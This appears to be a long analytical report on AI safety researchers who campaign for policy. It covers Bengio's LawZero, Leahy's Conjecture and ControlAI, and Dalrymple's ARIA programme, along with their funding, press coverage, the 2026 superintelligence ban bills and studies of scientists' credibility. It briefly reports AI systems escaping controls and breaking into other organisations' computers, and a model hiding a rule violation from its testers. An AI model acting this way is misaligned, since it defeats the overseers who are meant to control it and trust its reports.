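Ressa said that agreement among 40 people pulls a text towards the centre, and that governments should treat the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If she is right, the procedure restrains an alarmed co-chair more than a complacent one. Tucker and colleagues think it restrains everyone too much. They wanted the panel to set out competing scientific views, but found a consensus that smoothed over differences, with a note that no member endorsed every point. Readers of such a text cannot tell who gave way to whom, so it could conceal a chair's influence as easily as limit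 it.

The two assessments also overlap. Ressa told delegates that the UN panel had relied on the International AI Safety Report and cited it. An official who finds the same conclusion in both may think that two independent groups have confirmed it, when one group partly drew on the other and Bengio helped to lead both. Having another scientist chair one of them would reduce this problem and do more to separate the roles than another disclaimer, although that project would lose a chair whom governments know and have been willing to work with.

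### A warning from a public agency

Dalrymple was still a programme director at ARIA when he spoke to the Guardian in January 2026. In *Humanity 'may not have time' to prepare for risks posed by AI*, Milmo (2026) reported his warning that AI was moving so fast that people "may not have time" to make the most advanced systems safe first. He was concerned about AI that could outperform people at everything they do to get things done in the world. People would then lose the areas they need to dominate to keep control of their civilisation, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Expert warns about the safety risks posed by AI* (2026). He also thought the public sector understood much less than AI companies about how powerful the coming breakthroughs would be.

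He named no policy in the quoted remarks. Like his earlier public statements, they were a warning, and they matched what he had done with his own programme. Less than six weeks earlier, he had explained that AI was improving too quickly for ARIA's original plan. A listener could judge whether he believed what he told the newspaper by looking at where ARIA had moved its money.

Briefly's *World may not have time' to prepare for AI safety risks* mentions in its summary of the interview that ARIA is publicly funded but independent of the government. Milmo's opening sentence, however, calls Dalrymple a leading figure at "the UK government's scientific research agency", and the Jamaica Gleaner has "the UK Government's Aria agency". Neither phrase conveys the independence that ARIA's founders gave it, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that a government scientist had issued an official warning.

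ARIA's fixed terms limit how long directors can run a programme, but they do not govern what directors say in public. It is unconfirmed whether any other ARIA rule restricts their comments on policy. Dalrymple's silence about legislation might therefore reflect a condition of his job, a personal choice or the lack of a firm view, so it does not prove that an institution can keep a researcher out of politics.

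### Separate organisations, shared people

LawZero named a board and an advisory council in January 2026. A board can normally approve a budget and replace an executive, while an advisory council can only advise. Either is useful to a young nonprofit with a founder as famous as Yoshua Bengio, because its members can tell him he is wrong. But neither body automatically separates research from campaigning, and Bengio still directs the research while campaigning on AI policy.

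The board could have a scientist who does not report to Bengio approve LawZero's claims about its results, which might have caught the research director's overstatement about the 2026 theorem. It could also ask Bengio to mention his position at LawZero whenever he recommends safe-by-design AI to a government. No rule of either kind has been confirmed. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel do list LawZero among his affiliations, so readers can find out about his interest.

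Conjecture and ControlAI tried the opposite arrangement, with two organisations and many of the same people. Leahy, Miotti and Alfour all worked with both.

Having two organisations let a donor pay for the campaign without paying for cognitive emulation, and let a customer buy Conjecture's software without supporting a ban. The separation was less useful to a lawmaker who wanted to know whether the technical case for a ban came from people with no stake in it. A lawmaker who went from ControlAI to Conjecture for a second opinion would have heard the same view, possibly from the same person.

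That was not dishonest, since all of them had made their views public and ControlAI has never claimed to be a neutral assessor. Leahy's move to ControlAI in 2026 made his position even clearer. People who meet him now know he is there to argue for a ban, and Pielke asks advocates to be open in this way.

### Judging the person or checking the product

The obvious objection to all these arrangements is that people judge a statement by who makes it. Readers who have seen Bengio on television calling for a ban will not forget it when they read the disclaimer in an official report, and others may believe the report just because they admire him. Newspapers ignored the distinction between ARIA and the government, and a specialist institute attributed recommendations to a report that made none. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, accepts part of this objection. Its *IAP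 Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent the panel that wrote it.

The best reply is that procedure only has to produce something that people who distrust Bengio can check, not change their opinion of him. If a sceptic thinks the International AI Safety Report exaggerates the evidence that AI systems deceive people, he can read the cited studies and compare them with the text. He can also ask his own country's nominee, or a reviewer at Meta, whether they objected. He can do none of this with a speech, which usually includes only the evidence the speaker had time to mention.

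This seems right about what a report includes, but omissions are harder to check. A reader cannot look up a study that the writers left out, or know that a reviewer asked for a paragraph on it and did not get one. Tucker and colleagues therefore want the UN panel to publish summaries of its meetings and its responses to expert feedback. An outsider could then see whether the writers rejected reassuring evidence more often than alarming evidence, which a suspicious reader of a report chaired by Bengio would want to know.

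The AFP reporter's worry is harder to answer. If the people who know most about a danger only describe it, governments may thank them and do nothing. Britain and the EU both asked the UN panel how, without overstepping its mandate, it would tell them that its findings clearly called for action. The founding resolution leaves that to the Global Dialogue, but a forum of governments may have no expert present who is willing to say which policy would work. Somebody then has to make the case from outside, and the scientists on the panel are among the obvious candidates. Separating the roles in this way still leaves a need for researchers who campaign, and may even depend on them.

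## Whether campaigning brought the programmes attention, money or followers

One defence of campaigning, which takes time away from research, is that the publicity helps the programme. Journalists who quote a researcher may describe his work, and donors who share his fears may fund it. But a researcher such as Leahy could become well known through television without any engineers trying his method, cognitive emulation.

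A campaign cannot have brought in money that arrived before it began, and money that arrived afterwards may have had another cause. Bengio was already famous before he campaigned, and the AI incidents of summer 2026 made people more interested in everyone's warnings.

### Money

| Funding | Amount | The leader's campaigning by then |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, 2022 | About US$10 million | Leahy had not yet signed the pause letter |
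| Safeguarded AI, 2024 | £59 million over four years | Dalrymple had no known campaign for a policy |
| LawZero, June 2025 | Nearly US$30 million | Bengio had signed the pause letter and the extinction statement |
| LawZero, September 2026 | Up to C$300 million | Bengio had also signed the call for a ban |

Conjecture raised its $10 million before Leahy's best-known campaigns, so they cannot explain it. No later round has been confirmed, although investors were spending heavily on AI companies throughout the three years in which he both ran Conjecture and campaigned. Conjecture may have raised more money without announcing it. If it tried and failed, his campaigning is one possible reason, since investors might hesitate to back a chief executive who was asking governments to halt much of the industry. Another is Conjecture's weak research output, which the company itself admitted.

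Dalrymple had his budget well before newspapers reported his warning in January 2026, and ARIA justified the programme on other grounds, none of which required believing that AI might cause human extinction. According to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), balancing Britain's power grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3. A saving of 1 per cent would therefore be worth £70 million a year, more than the programme's budget. ARIA also pointed out that very little money had gone into quantitative approaches to AI safety, and it compared the guarantees it wanted with those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

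Reports of LawZero's launch funding differ. The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* put it at nearly $30 million, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian article from November 2026, gives $40 million. Both describe money that philanthropic backers had given by the launch, so the higher figure probably does not include a later grant. The most likely explanation is that the Canadian article uses Canadian dollars, though it does not state its currency. At the June 2025 rate of about C$1.37 to the US dollar, US$30 million was about C$41 million.

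LawZero has since announced a Gates Foundation grant of unconfirmed size and the commitment from Canada and Germany, which could be worth about seven times the launch funding.

Bengio's campaigning probably helped with some of the launch donors, who also fund policy campaigns and knew him as a signatory of a letter that one of them had organised. But he also had a Turing Award, and LeCun, who shares it, raised more than $1 billion for AMI Labs. LeCun's money came from investors who expect a return, so the sums are not directly comparable, but a famous scientist can evidently raise money for an alternative to current AI while dismissing the danger that Bengio warns about.

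The reason for the government money is less clear. Canada and Germany had named LawZero as a possible area of cooperation five months before the Hugging Face attack, so the summer's incidents cannot fully explain it. They may have made it easier for the two governments to justify spending so much.

### Attention

The press covers both Leahy and Bengio a lot, but treats their research differently. The sample below consists of three pieces about each man, all from July to November 2026. It is not random, and it is too small to represent the rest of their coverage.

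IBTimes UK's *AI Whistleblower Warns Superintelligence Could Overtake Human Control by 2027* reports Leahy's view that AI could improve itself very quickly once it matched the best AI engineers, and that alignment could take decades of work by mathematicians, neuroscientists, philosophers and others. gcoleman86's newsletter article *The Man Who Built AI Says It Could Kill Us All* lists Leahy's appearances on Fox News, CNN and the BBC, and mentions Conjecture only as an alignment research company that he founded and left. *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*, by the podcast host Ashby (2026), summarises an interview in which Leahy described the Hugging Face attack and argued for a global ban. None of the three is confirmed to explain cognitive emulation.

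Both written articles repeat Leahy's point that engineers can calculate how a bridge will behave before they build it, whereas AI developers find out what a model can do only after they build it. Conjecture's roadmap had used the bridge comparison as a reason for hope, but the 2026 articles use it only as a reason for alarm. Readers learned what Leahy thinks is wrong with current AI but not what he had proposed to build instead.

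Two of the headlines call him a whistleblower, and the third calls him the man who built AI. None indicates that he had spent four years running a company with its own method.

The coverage of Bengio is more informative about his research. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presents Scientist AI as a system without agency that would watch other companies' models and block them when necessary. Be Giant explains that the system has no goals of its own and describes how the guardrail would estimate the chance of harm. The CBS News interview in November covered LawZero's attempt to train AI without teaching it to cheat.

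That result depends heavily on which articles are in the sample. Two of the three are about LawZero, so they were almost bound to mention its main project. Be Giant's article is also an excerpt from a book of Canadian ideas for 2027, and its prediction that Canada "will show the world that a trustworthy version of AI is possible" is closer to promotion than to reporting. Digital Journal was covering LawZero's new mathematical argument for the safety of its design, so Bengio's agenda made the news there because his organisation had published research. By then Leahy no longer had a research programme that could produce publications.

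Dalrymple is not in the sample because the newspaper stories about him in January 2026 all drew on one interview with the Guardian. Including them would have counted that interview several times.

Bengio's fame can also win support for the ban without helping Scientist AI. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, calls Bengio the most-cited computer scientist of all time and cites his warnings as a reason to prohibit superintelligence. A reader convinced by this would have a reason to support the ban, but no particular reason to give money to LawZero.

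### Researchers and companies

No AI company is confirmed to have adopted any of the three designs. It is too early to expect adoption of Scientist AI, since LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant. The same article says Scientist AI will check the actions of systems such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, but no agreement with either company is confirmed.

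Most of the people known to be working on Scientist AI are LawZero's own staff. LawZero had 15 researchers at its launch, according to The Decoder, and planned to hire more. Bengio's reputation probably made recruiting easier. But employees are weaker evidence of a following than an independent group that takes up an idea and pays for the work itself. Conjecture once had about twenty staff, but no outside group is confirmed to have continued work on cognitive emulation since Leahy announced the company's end.

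Safeguarded AI has outside researchers because ARIA pays them. The agency offered its £59 million to researchers and engineers from many disciplines and institutions, beginning with a £3.5 million call in one of the programme's three technical areas. Some applicants may already have believed in guaranteed safety, while others may have adapted existing work on formal verification to suit the call. The number of funded teams would therefore reflect ARIA's budget at least as much as the appeal of Dalrymple's ideas.

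Dalrymple's best-known recruit was Bengio, whose support he won by working on a paper with him. Ten months after becoming the programme's scientific director, Bengio founded his own organisation to pursue a different design.

Comparing the programmes by citations would not be fair. Bengio co-wrote the founding papers of Guaranteed Safe AI and Scientist AI, so many researchers would read either because of his name. Conjecture mostly explained cognitive emulation in online essays, which academics are less likely to cite. Critics also cite papers they think are wrong. It would be more informative if a company or research group said it had taken up one of these agendas because of the agenda leader's public warnings, but there is no confirmed example.

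### The bills of September 2026

The campaign for a ban has found followers more easily. In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States proposed bills to prohibit superintelligence. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, linked the two bills to growing fears of AI systems escaping human control. The bills are a good place to look for evidence of whether campaigning for a ban helps safe-by-design research.

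#### The British bill

On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI drafted it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Whether Leahy worked on the text is unconfirmed.

ControlAI had a draft of its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* by May 2026, though the version Sobel presented may differ in some details. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage Britain's security because it can overcome or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Anyone who tries to develop one, or recklessly risks doing so, could go to prison for life. A court could fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is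 greater.

The draft does not name, fund or exempt safe-by-design research. A developer accused of intentionally working towards superintelligence could not defend himself by showing that he meant to do good, that he followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was a by-product of other research. If the charge was recklessness, the court would have to consider any extra precautions he had taken, but precautions for managing a superintelligence once it existed would not count. The draft's position is close to Leahy's view that nobody should work on a controllable superintelligence until a ban is in force.

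The draft would also require developers to take precautions against improving what it calls precursor skills. These are the abilities to attack computers, manipulate people into causing harm, acquire money, or develop dangerous technology such as weapons, with little or no human direction. The rule could cover Scientist AI, even though a system that only reports probabilities does not break into computers by itself. Under the draft, a system can have a precursor skill even if people carry out the steps, provided they do so at the system's direction. If a criminal could get a complete plan of attack by asking Scientist AI enough questions, a court would have to decide whether the system was directing the criminal or the other way round.

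Safeguarded AI could conflict with a different clause, which prohibits automated AI research. The ban covers using AI to design or validate other AI systems when the AI influences the methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. Dalrymple's original plan relied on untrusted AI to search for proofs about an AI controller. His successors could probably comply by approving each stage of such a search, but they would lose some of the speed they hope to gain from automation. The firewalls are less likely to conflict with the clause because they are ordinary software.

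Cognitive emulation might benefit a little from the draft, which would require developers to filter training data, avoid rewarding precursor skills and identify other abilities that could improve those skills. Complying would be easier for developers who knew in advance what their systems could do, as Conjecture hoped to. Yet the draft gives such systems no preference, although Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, used to work at Conjecture. This is evidence against any suspicion that the campaign was a way to sell Conjecture's software, but it is weak evidence because Conjecture had little left to sell by May 2026.

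The bill is unlikely to pass because it is a private member's bill, which an MP introduces without the government's backing, and such bills rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support it but was considering narrower measures against risks to national security. The bill's next stage has no confirmed date.

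#### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, when *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, called it "forthcoming". They unveiled the bill on 23 September, before it had a number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

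Their bill goes further than ControlAI's. It would ban superintelligence permanently and also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before development and get approval before deployment. A person who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could be dissolved.

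Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* does not mention safe-by-design research. Neither does their later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reproduced in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. It is unconfirmed whether the bill's full text funds or exempts such research.

The bill's definition of superintelligence would make a sufficiently intelligent Scientist AI illegal, even if Bengio is right that intelligence without goals or the means to act is much less dangerous. On 3 September the definition covered any system that matched or exceeded human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Some products already on sale might have qualified. The later release refers more narrowly to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover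 AI that could disempower humanity, but a system needs to meet only one of the two conditions, and the condition about cognitive performance applies whether or not the system has goals.

In practice this might not matter much to LawZero. If the ban worked, nobody would need a superintelligent guardrail, because there would be no superintelligent agents. LawZero could still offer a weaker predictor in the United States once the new department approved it. The ban would mainly limit Bengio's use of more capable predictors to help scientists.

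Another part of the bill might bring LawZero customers. Roll Call reports that the bill would prohibit systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. Companies would then need to show that their models could not deceive anyone, and LawZero is trying to build AI that is honest by design. The bill would create the same demand for any other method that worked.

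ControlAI's part in the American bill is less clear than its part in the British one. Miotti wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI had spent months sharing its own draft with congressional offices in both parties, but he did not claim that it had written the Sanders–Casar bill. The two texts may be related, since ControlAI's British draft also restricts "precursors" and covers weapons and deception. But Miotti described a law that would leave other AI development alone, and he argued that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. Sanders and Casar included a general pause, so they did not simply adopt ControlAI's proposal.

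Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was not speaking for his employer. Bagiński and Buteau had asked for public statements like these in 2025, and Neel had doubted that more than 50 employees would ever make them. The article does not say how many other employees endorsed the bill, so it does not prove him wrong. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the problem seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

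The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Members of Congress were still calling for a ban in late November, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, but there is no confirmed vote on the bill. If it doesn't pass before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

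#### Campaigning or the summer's incidents

Sanders's office said the law was necessary because AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently escaped controls or entered other organisations' computers, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) also noted that his announcement referred to the Hugging Face attack. Leahy had been leading ControlAI's American campaign for several months by then. He may have made a ban seem more reasonable to some members of Congress, but Sanders could have proposed much the same bill without hearing from him.

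ControlAI has a better claim to credit for the British bill. It wrote the text, and Sobel was already calling for the regulation of superintelligence seven months before the Hugging Face attack, in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Labour's manifesto also gave him a reason to act, since it had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI. He also worked with ControlAI on an amendment to another bill, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency.

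Sobel describes the danger much as the campaign does. In Ashby's summary, Leahy says that superintelligence is "not a weapon or tool" but an adversary. Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome, before he introduced the bill, that it "would not be a weapon a country could possess and wield" but a threat in its own right. One would expect this similarity if the campaign had persuaded Sobel, though both men may have got the idea from someone else.

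Even in Britain, events seem to have brought in supporters quickly. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building superintelligence thought it could kill everyone. Within three days, according to Miotti, more than 70 parliamentarians had publicly asked the prime minister to adopt ControlAI's bill. Many may have done so because of Coxon or the summer's incidents, but they had a specific bill to support because ControlAI had written one months earlier.

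## Whether audiences trust a scientist less for taking a policy position

A campaign can win supporters for a bill and still make other people trust its leaders less. Social scientists usually study the effect on trust by describing a fictional scientist, varying what he says or does about policy, and asking people how much they believe him. Most of these experiments concern climate scientists and American audiences. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has run one with an AI researcher as the speaker, so judgments about the effect on Bengio, Leahy or Dalrymple have to rely on evidence from another field.

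### Recommending a policy

In 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment on this question, which they published in 2017. They surveyed 1,235 Americans, according to The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*. Participants read a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work. The post varied across six levels of advocacy. At the lowest, Wilson reported evidence, such as carbon dioxide in the air passing 400 parts per million. In other versions he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for action without saying what kind, or backed a particular measure.

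A member of the team described the results in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Participants found Wilson as credible when he called for unspecified action as when he reported evidence. Calling for lower emissions from coal-fired power stations did not reduce his credibility either. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes that fall as slight.

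Wilson backed a specific policy in both the coal post and the nuclear post, so he probably lost credibility because of which policy he backed rather than because he backed one at all. This is reassuring for Dalrymple, whose warnings resemble the call for unspecified action. For Bengio and Leahy, it suggests that how much credibility they lose depends on what people think of a ban.

Many Americans may be sympathetic to the campaigners. In autumn 2026 the blogger thezvi, who shares many of the campaigners' fears, relayed a report of a national poll in which nearly eight in ten people favoured slowing or stopping AI development. But slowing AI is a milder demand than banning superintelligence. He also quoted a pollster who ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters. People who have barely thought about a ban could still turn against it and the scientists who support it.

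Simon Donner, a scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed Kotcher's findings but warned that they should "not be mistaken as a green light" for scientists to say anything they like, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017). His caution seems right, because participants saw only one post, not the interview it promoted, and rated every version as more scientific than political. Conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he recommended anything.

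Some of the same researchers then tried other subjects. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) surveyed 2,453 Americans about a scientist who discussed flu, marijuana, climate change or severe weather. The scientist either gave only information or also backed a solution, which could be controversial or uncontroversial. They later found errors in their data and published new figures in *Correction* (2019). Compared with giving only information, backing a controversial solution changed the scientist's credibility score by −0.38 for flu, −0.17 for marijuana, −0.01 for climate change and +0.26 for severe weather. Of the decreases, only the one for flu was statistically significant.

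A controversial recommendation can raise a scientist's credibility on one subject and lower it on another. The effect depended partly on the motives people saw in the scientist, especially a desire to serve or persuade the public. Perceived motives matter for anyone who, like Bengio, has something to gain from being believed.

### Joining protests

In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) found that environmental scientists do lose some credibility when they protest. In each of two experiments, participants read about two environmental scientists and rated both. In the first, 491 Americans compared an activist, who attended rallies and wrote to politicians, with a scientist who explained research in the media. They rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 5.65.

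That gap is a standardised difference, or *d*, of 0.15. *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings vary. Researchers usually call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Participants also thought the activist slightly more hypocritical, but they did not rate the activist as significantly less moral or agree significantly less with what the activist wrote.

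In the second experiment, 636 Americans read about an activist whom police had arrested for trying to block trains, and about a scientist who taught and organised lectures. The costs were larger:

| What participants rated | Arrested activist | Other scientist | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise (out of 7) | 5.42 | 6.24 | 0.63 |
| Credibility of findings (out of 10) | 6.71 | 8.15 | 0.54 |
| Trust in the scientist's field (out of 7) | 5.13 | 5.52 | 0.25 |

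In the last row, one scientist's conduct made people trust others in the same field a little less, which supports the general worry behind the allegation that Conjecture's outreach lost goodwill for other safety researchers. Trust fell most among people who already had little trust in science, and it fell more on the political right than on the left. Participants still rated the arrested activist well above the middle of every scale.

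Both experiments may exaggerate how much activism reduces trust in a scientist. In the first, the scientist who avoided activism claimed to speak "as a neutral expert", while the activist said they saw no strong divide between research and activism. Participants may have reacted to those sentences more than to the rallies. In the second, the description of the other scientist mentioned giving "evidence-based information", but the activist's description did not. Reading the two profiles one after the other would also have made the contrast obvious.

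Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, found that Americans trusted environmental scientists in general about equally whether or not one had supported a protest. The 2,856 participants were given an article about a protest against offshore drilling, in which an environmental scientist joined the protest, only endorsed it, or did not appear. The results were 38 times as likely if the scientist's involvement made no difference to that trust as if it did.

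For trust in the scientist himself, the same ratio was below 2, which is too weak to support a firm conclusion. The experiment also had no version in which the scientist stayed out of the dispute, so it cannot show how taking a side affected trust in him. His support for the protesters did not turn participants against drilling or lead them to donate more to climate groups.

Signing petitions and briefing officials are more like attending rallies and writing to politicians than blocking a train, so the small effect in Thürmer's first experiment is probably the better guide to Bengio's and Leahy's cases.

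### Taking a side in party politics

The largest losses of trust appear when scientists take sides between parties. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, studied *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden in the 2020 American presidential election. In the summer of 2021 he showed half of 4,260 Americans a summary of the endorsement and the other half an announcement about the journal's new visual design. He analysed the answers of the 3,885 who preferred Biden or Donald Trump.

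Reading about the endorsement made Trump supporters trust *Nature* less, by 0.85 standard deviations on whether it was well informed and 0.63 on whether it was unbiased. When Zhang offered them articles about vaccines and new COVID variants, 37.1 per cent of Trump supporters who had instead read about the design chose one from *Nature*. The endorsement reduced that share by 14.2 percentage points. It also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. It raised Biden supporters' trust in *Nature* only slightly, and there was little evidence that it changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

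Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure *Nature* had made one. If AI audiences react the same way, Bengio may lose little by repeating a position people already associate with him, while a researcher taking a public position for the first time could lose more.

Weaker party signals also have a cost. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included political posts based on real tweets. They compared each kind of profile with a politically neutral one:

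| The scientist's posts | Change in credibility | Change in willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | −39% | −42% |
| Moderately Republican | −9% | −8% |
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | −4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | −10.7% |

A second sample of 2,000 produced the same main results. These averages hide a partisan split. Democrats rated Democratic scientists about as highly as neutral ones and rated Republican ones lower, while Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican scientists. Among 135 journalists, many of them liberal, Republican scientists lost 33 per cent of their credibility, while Democratic scientists lost a statistically insignificant 5 per cent.

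Researchers can lose some trust even when they only report findings. In a further test with economists, Alabrese and colleagues found that sharing research on a politically charged subject lowered an economist's credibility with people whose views the research contradicted. Someone who thinks fears about AI are absurd may therefore distrust the International AI Safety Report whoever chairs it.

Neither Bengio nor Leahy is asking people to vote for a party, so the figures for strong partisans are a poor guide to how much trust either scientist might lose by backing a petition. The call for a ban also has supporters on both the left and the right. That could change if voters start to associate a ban with Bernie Sanders, whose bill would impose one. Scientists might then look partisan for a position they had taken for years.

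### What people say they want from scientists

People are fairly tolerant of advocacy when researchers ask them about scientists in general. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023 for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Only 23 per cent disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, and 21 per cent disagreed that they should be more involved in making policy. About a quarter of respondents took no side on questions like these. A much larger majority, 83 per cent, wanted scientists to communicate with the public about science.

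People who already trusted scientists were much keener for scientists to be involved in policy, while conservatives and people on the right were less keen. In an American survey that Thürmer and colleagues cite, 67 per cent of Democrats wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates, compared with 35 per cent of Republicans.

These answers don't predict how someone will react to a particular scientist. A person can approve of advocacy in principle and still resent a scientist who wants a nuclear power station nearby. But the surveys do suggest that the public as a whole doesn't expect scientists to keep quiet about policy, so a researcher who supports a ban isn't breaking a generally accepted rule.

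### From climate scientists to AI researchers

Bengio has a rival design to promote, which gives listeners a reason to doubt him. Kotcher's participants had no such reason to doubt Dr Wilson, who recommended nuclear power but didn't run a company that built reactors. *There is not one public*, a study of how Americans judge scientists, describes earlier interviews about environmental management. People supported it less when they suspected that the decision-makers cared more about their own research goals than about the environment. That suggests Bengio could lose more trust than Wilson did, though there is no confirmed measurement of how much.

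AI researchers also disagree more about the danger itself than climate scientists do. Zhang showed his participants a statement that 97 per cent of climate scientists accept that human activity is changing the climate. A climate scientist can still point to that agreement when a listener dislikes his policy, but Bengio can't do this for the risk of extinction, which LeCun and others reject. Listeners who can't judge the technical argument may use a researcher's policy position as a clue to whether he is reliable, and taking a position would then do more harm to his credibility. Or they may decide that everyone in the field has taken a side, and not hold it against Bengio in particular.

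People may see AI researchers differently from climate scientists. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* criticises earlier research for assuming that all scientific occupations are the same. Alabrese and colleagues also found that people gave more credibility to senior scientists and to those at highly ranked institutions, though a scientist's politics mattered more than either. Seniority and affiliation would favour Bengio over Leahy whatever they said about policy.

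The general public may also be the wrong audience to survey, since other researchers decide whether to join LawZero, review its papers or test its claims. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes losing credibility with the public from losing it with colleagues, who might doubt that a campaigner can produce objective work. A public survey can't detect a loss of credibility among colleagues. Alabrese and colleagues surveyed 128 scientists, who expected political posts to damage a scientist's credibility more than they actually did. If AI researchers make the same mistake, some may be keeping quiet to avoid damage they overestimate.

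### Lawmakers

Lawmakers can question a researcher at length and ask someone else whether he is right. There is no confirmed experiment on how they react to AI researchers who campaign. The available figures come from ControlAI, which has an interest in showing that its method works.

ControlAI's own British figures, 112 supporters and more than 150 lawmakers briefed, suggest a high success rate. If all 112 had attended a briefing, it would be:

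112 ÷ 150 ≈ 75 per cent

The true rate would be a little lower, because ControlAI briefed more than 150 lawmakers. The number it approached is unconfirmed and matters more. About 37 per cent of those approached became supporters if ControlAI had to contact 300 to get its meetings, but only 8 per cent did if it contacted all of the roughly 1,400 members of the two houses of Parliament. Those who accepted an invitation were probably already more worried about AI.

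The American figures are less informative. ControlAI's count of more than 100 people briefed includes both members of Congress and congressional staff, and briefing a staffer does not mean the member agrees. There is no confirmed count of how many of them came to support a ban.

Even a complete count would measure support for a campaign, not trust in the people running it. A lawmaker might sign because he found ControlAI's staff convincing, because constituents had written to him, or because he had read about the Hugging Face attack. To find out whether ControlAI's position on a ban helped or hurt, someone would have to compare its briefings with similar ones by people who took no position.

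According to thezvi, writing in autumn 2026, Representative Greg Casar, who later sponsored the American bill with Sanders, became worried about extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both writers openly want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, but this evidently did not keep Casar from taking their account of the danger seriously.

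Soares told the magazine Intelligencer, in an interview thezvi quotes, that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. That autumn he arranged to meet one representative in Washington, and about six members came through the room, asking "How much time do we have?" and "What do we do?" An expert who refuses to discuss policy can answer only the first question. For these members, an adviser who took a policy position may have been more useful than a neutral one.

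A Senate hearing on rogue AI agents the same autumn had a different mix of witnesses, including the president of METR, the chief executive of Apollo Research, which also tests AI systems, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Tenobrus, an online commentator who watched the hearing, thought the senators already knew a lot about the Hugging Face attack. He reported that one asked whether to make recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, illegal. He also thought they all wanted new legislation and stricter liability for AI developers. If he was right, recent events had made the senators receptive before any witness spoke.

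thezvi gives much of the credit for Congress's new interest to the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Nothing in these accounts links Casar's change of mind or the crowd at Soares's meeting to ControlAI. They are also second-hand and come from people pleased by what they saw. A member of Congress who thought Soares was a crank would not have come to his meeting, and so would not appear in the story.

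### An experiment that would settle the point

Researchers could test the effect by showing participants the same AI finding but describing the scientist behind it differently. Participants might read that in one trial out of five, a leading AI model hid from its testers that it had broken a rule. Everyone would read the same account of the scientist's prizes, university and experience. One group would learn that he takes no position on AI policy, and another that he backs a ban on superintelligence. A third would learn that he backs the ban and also leads a project to build a safer rival to the model he tested.

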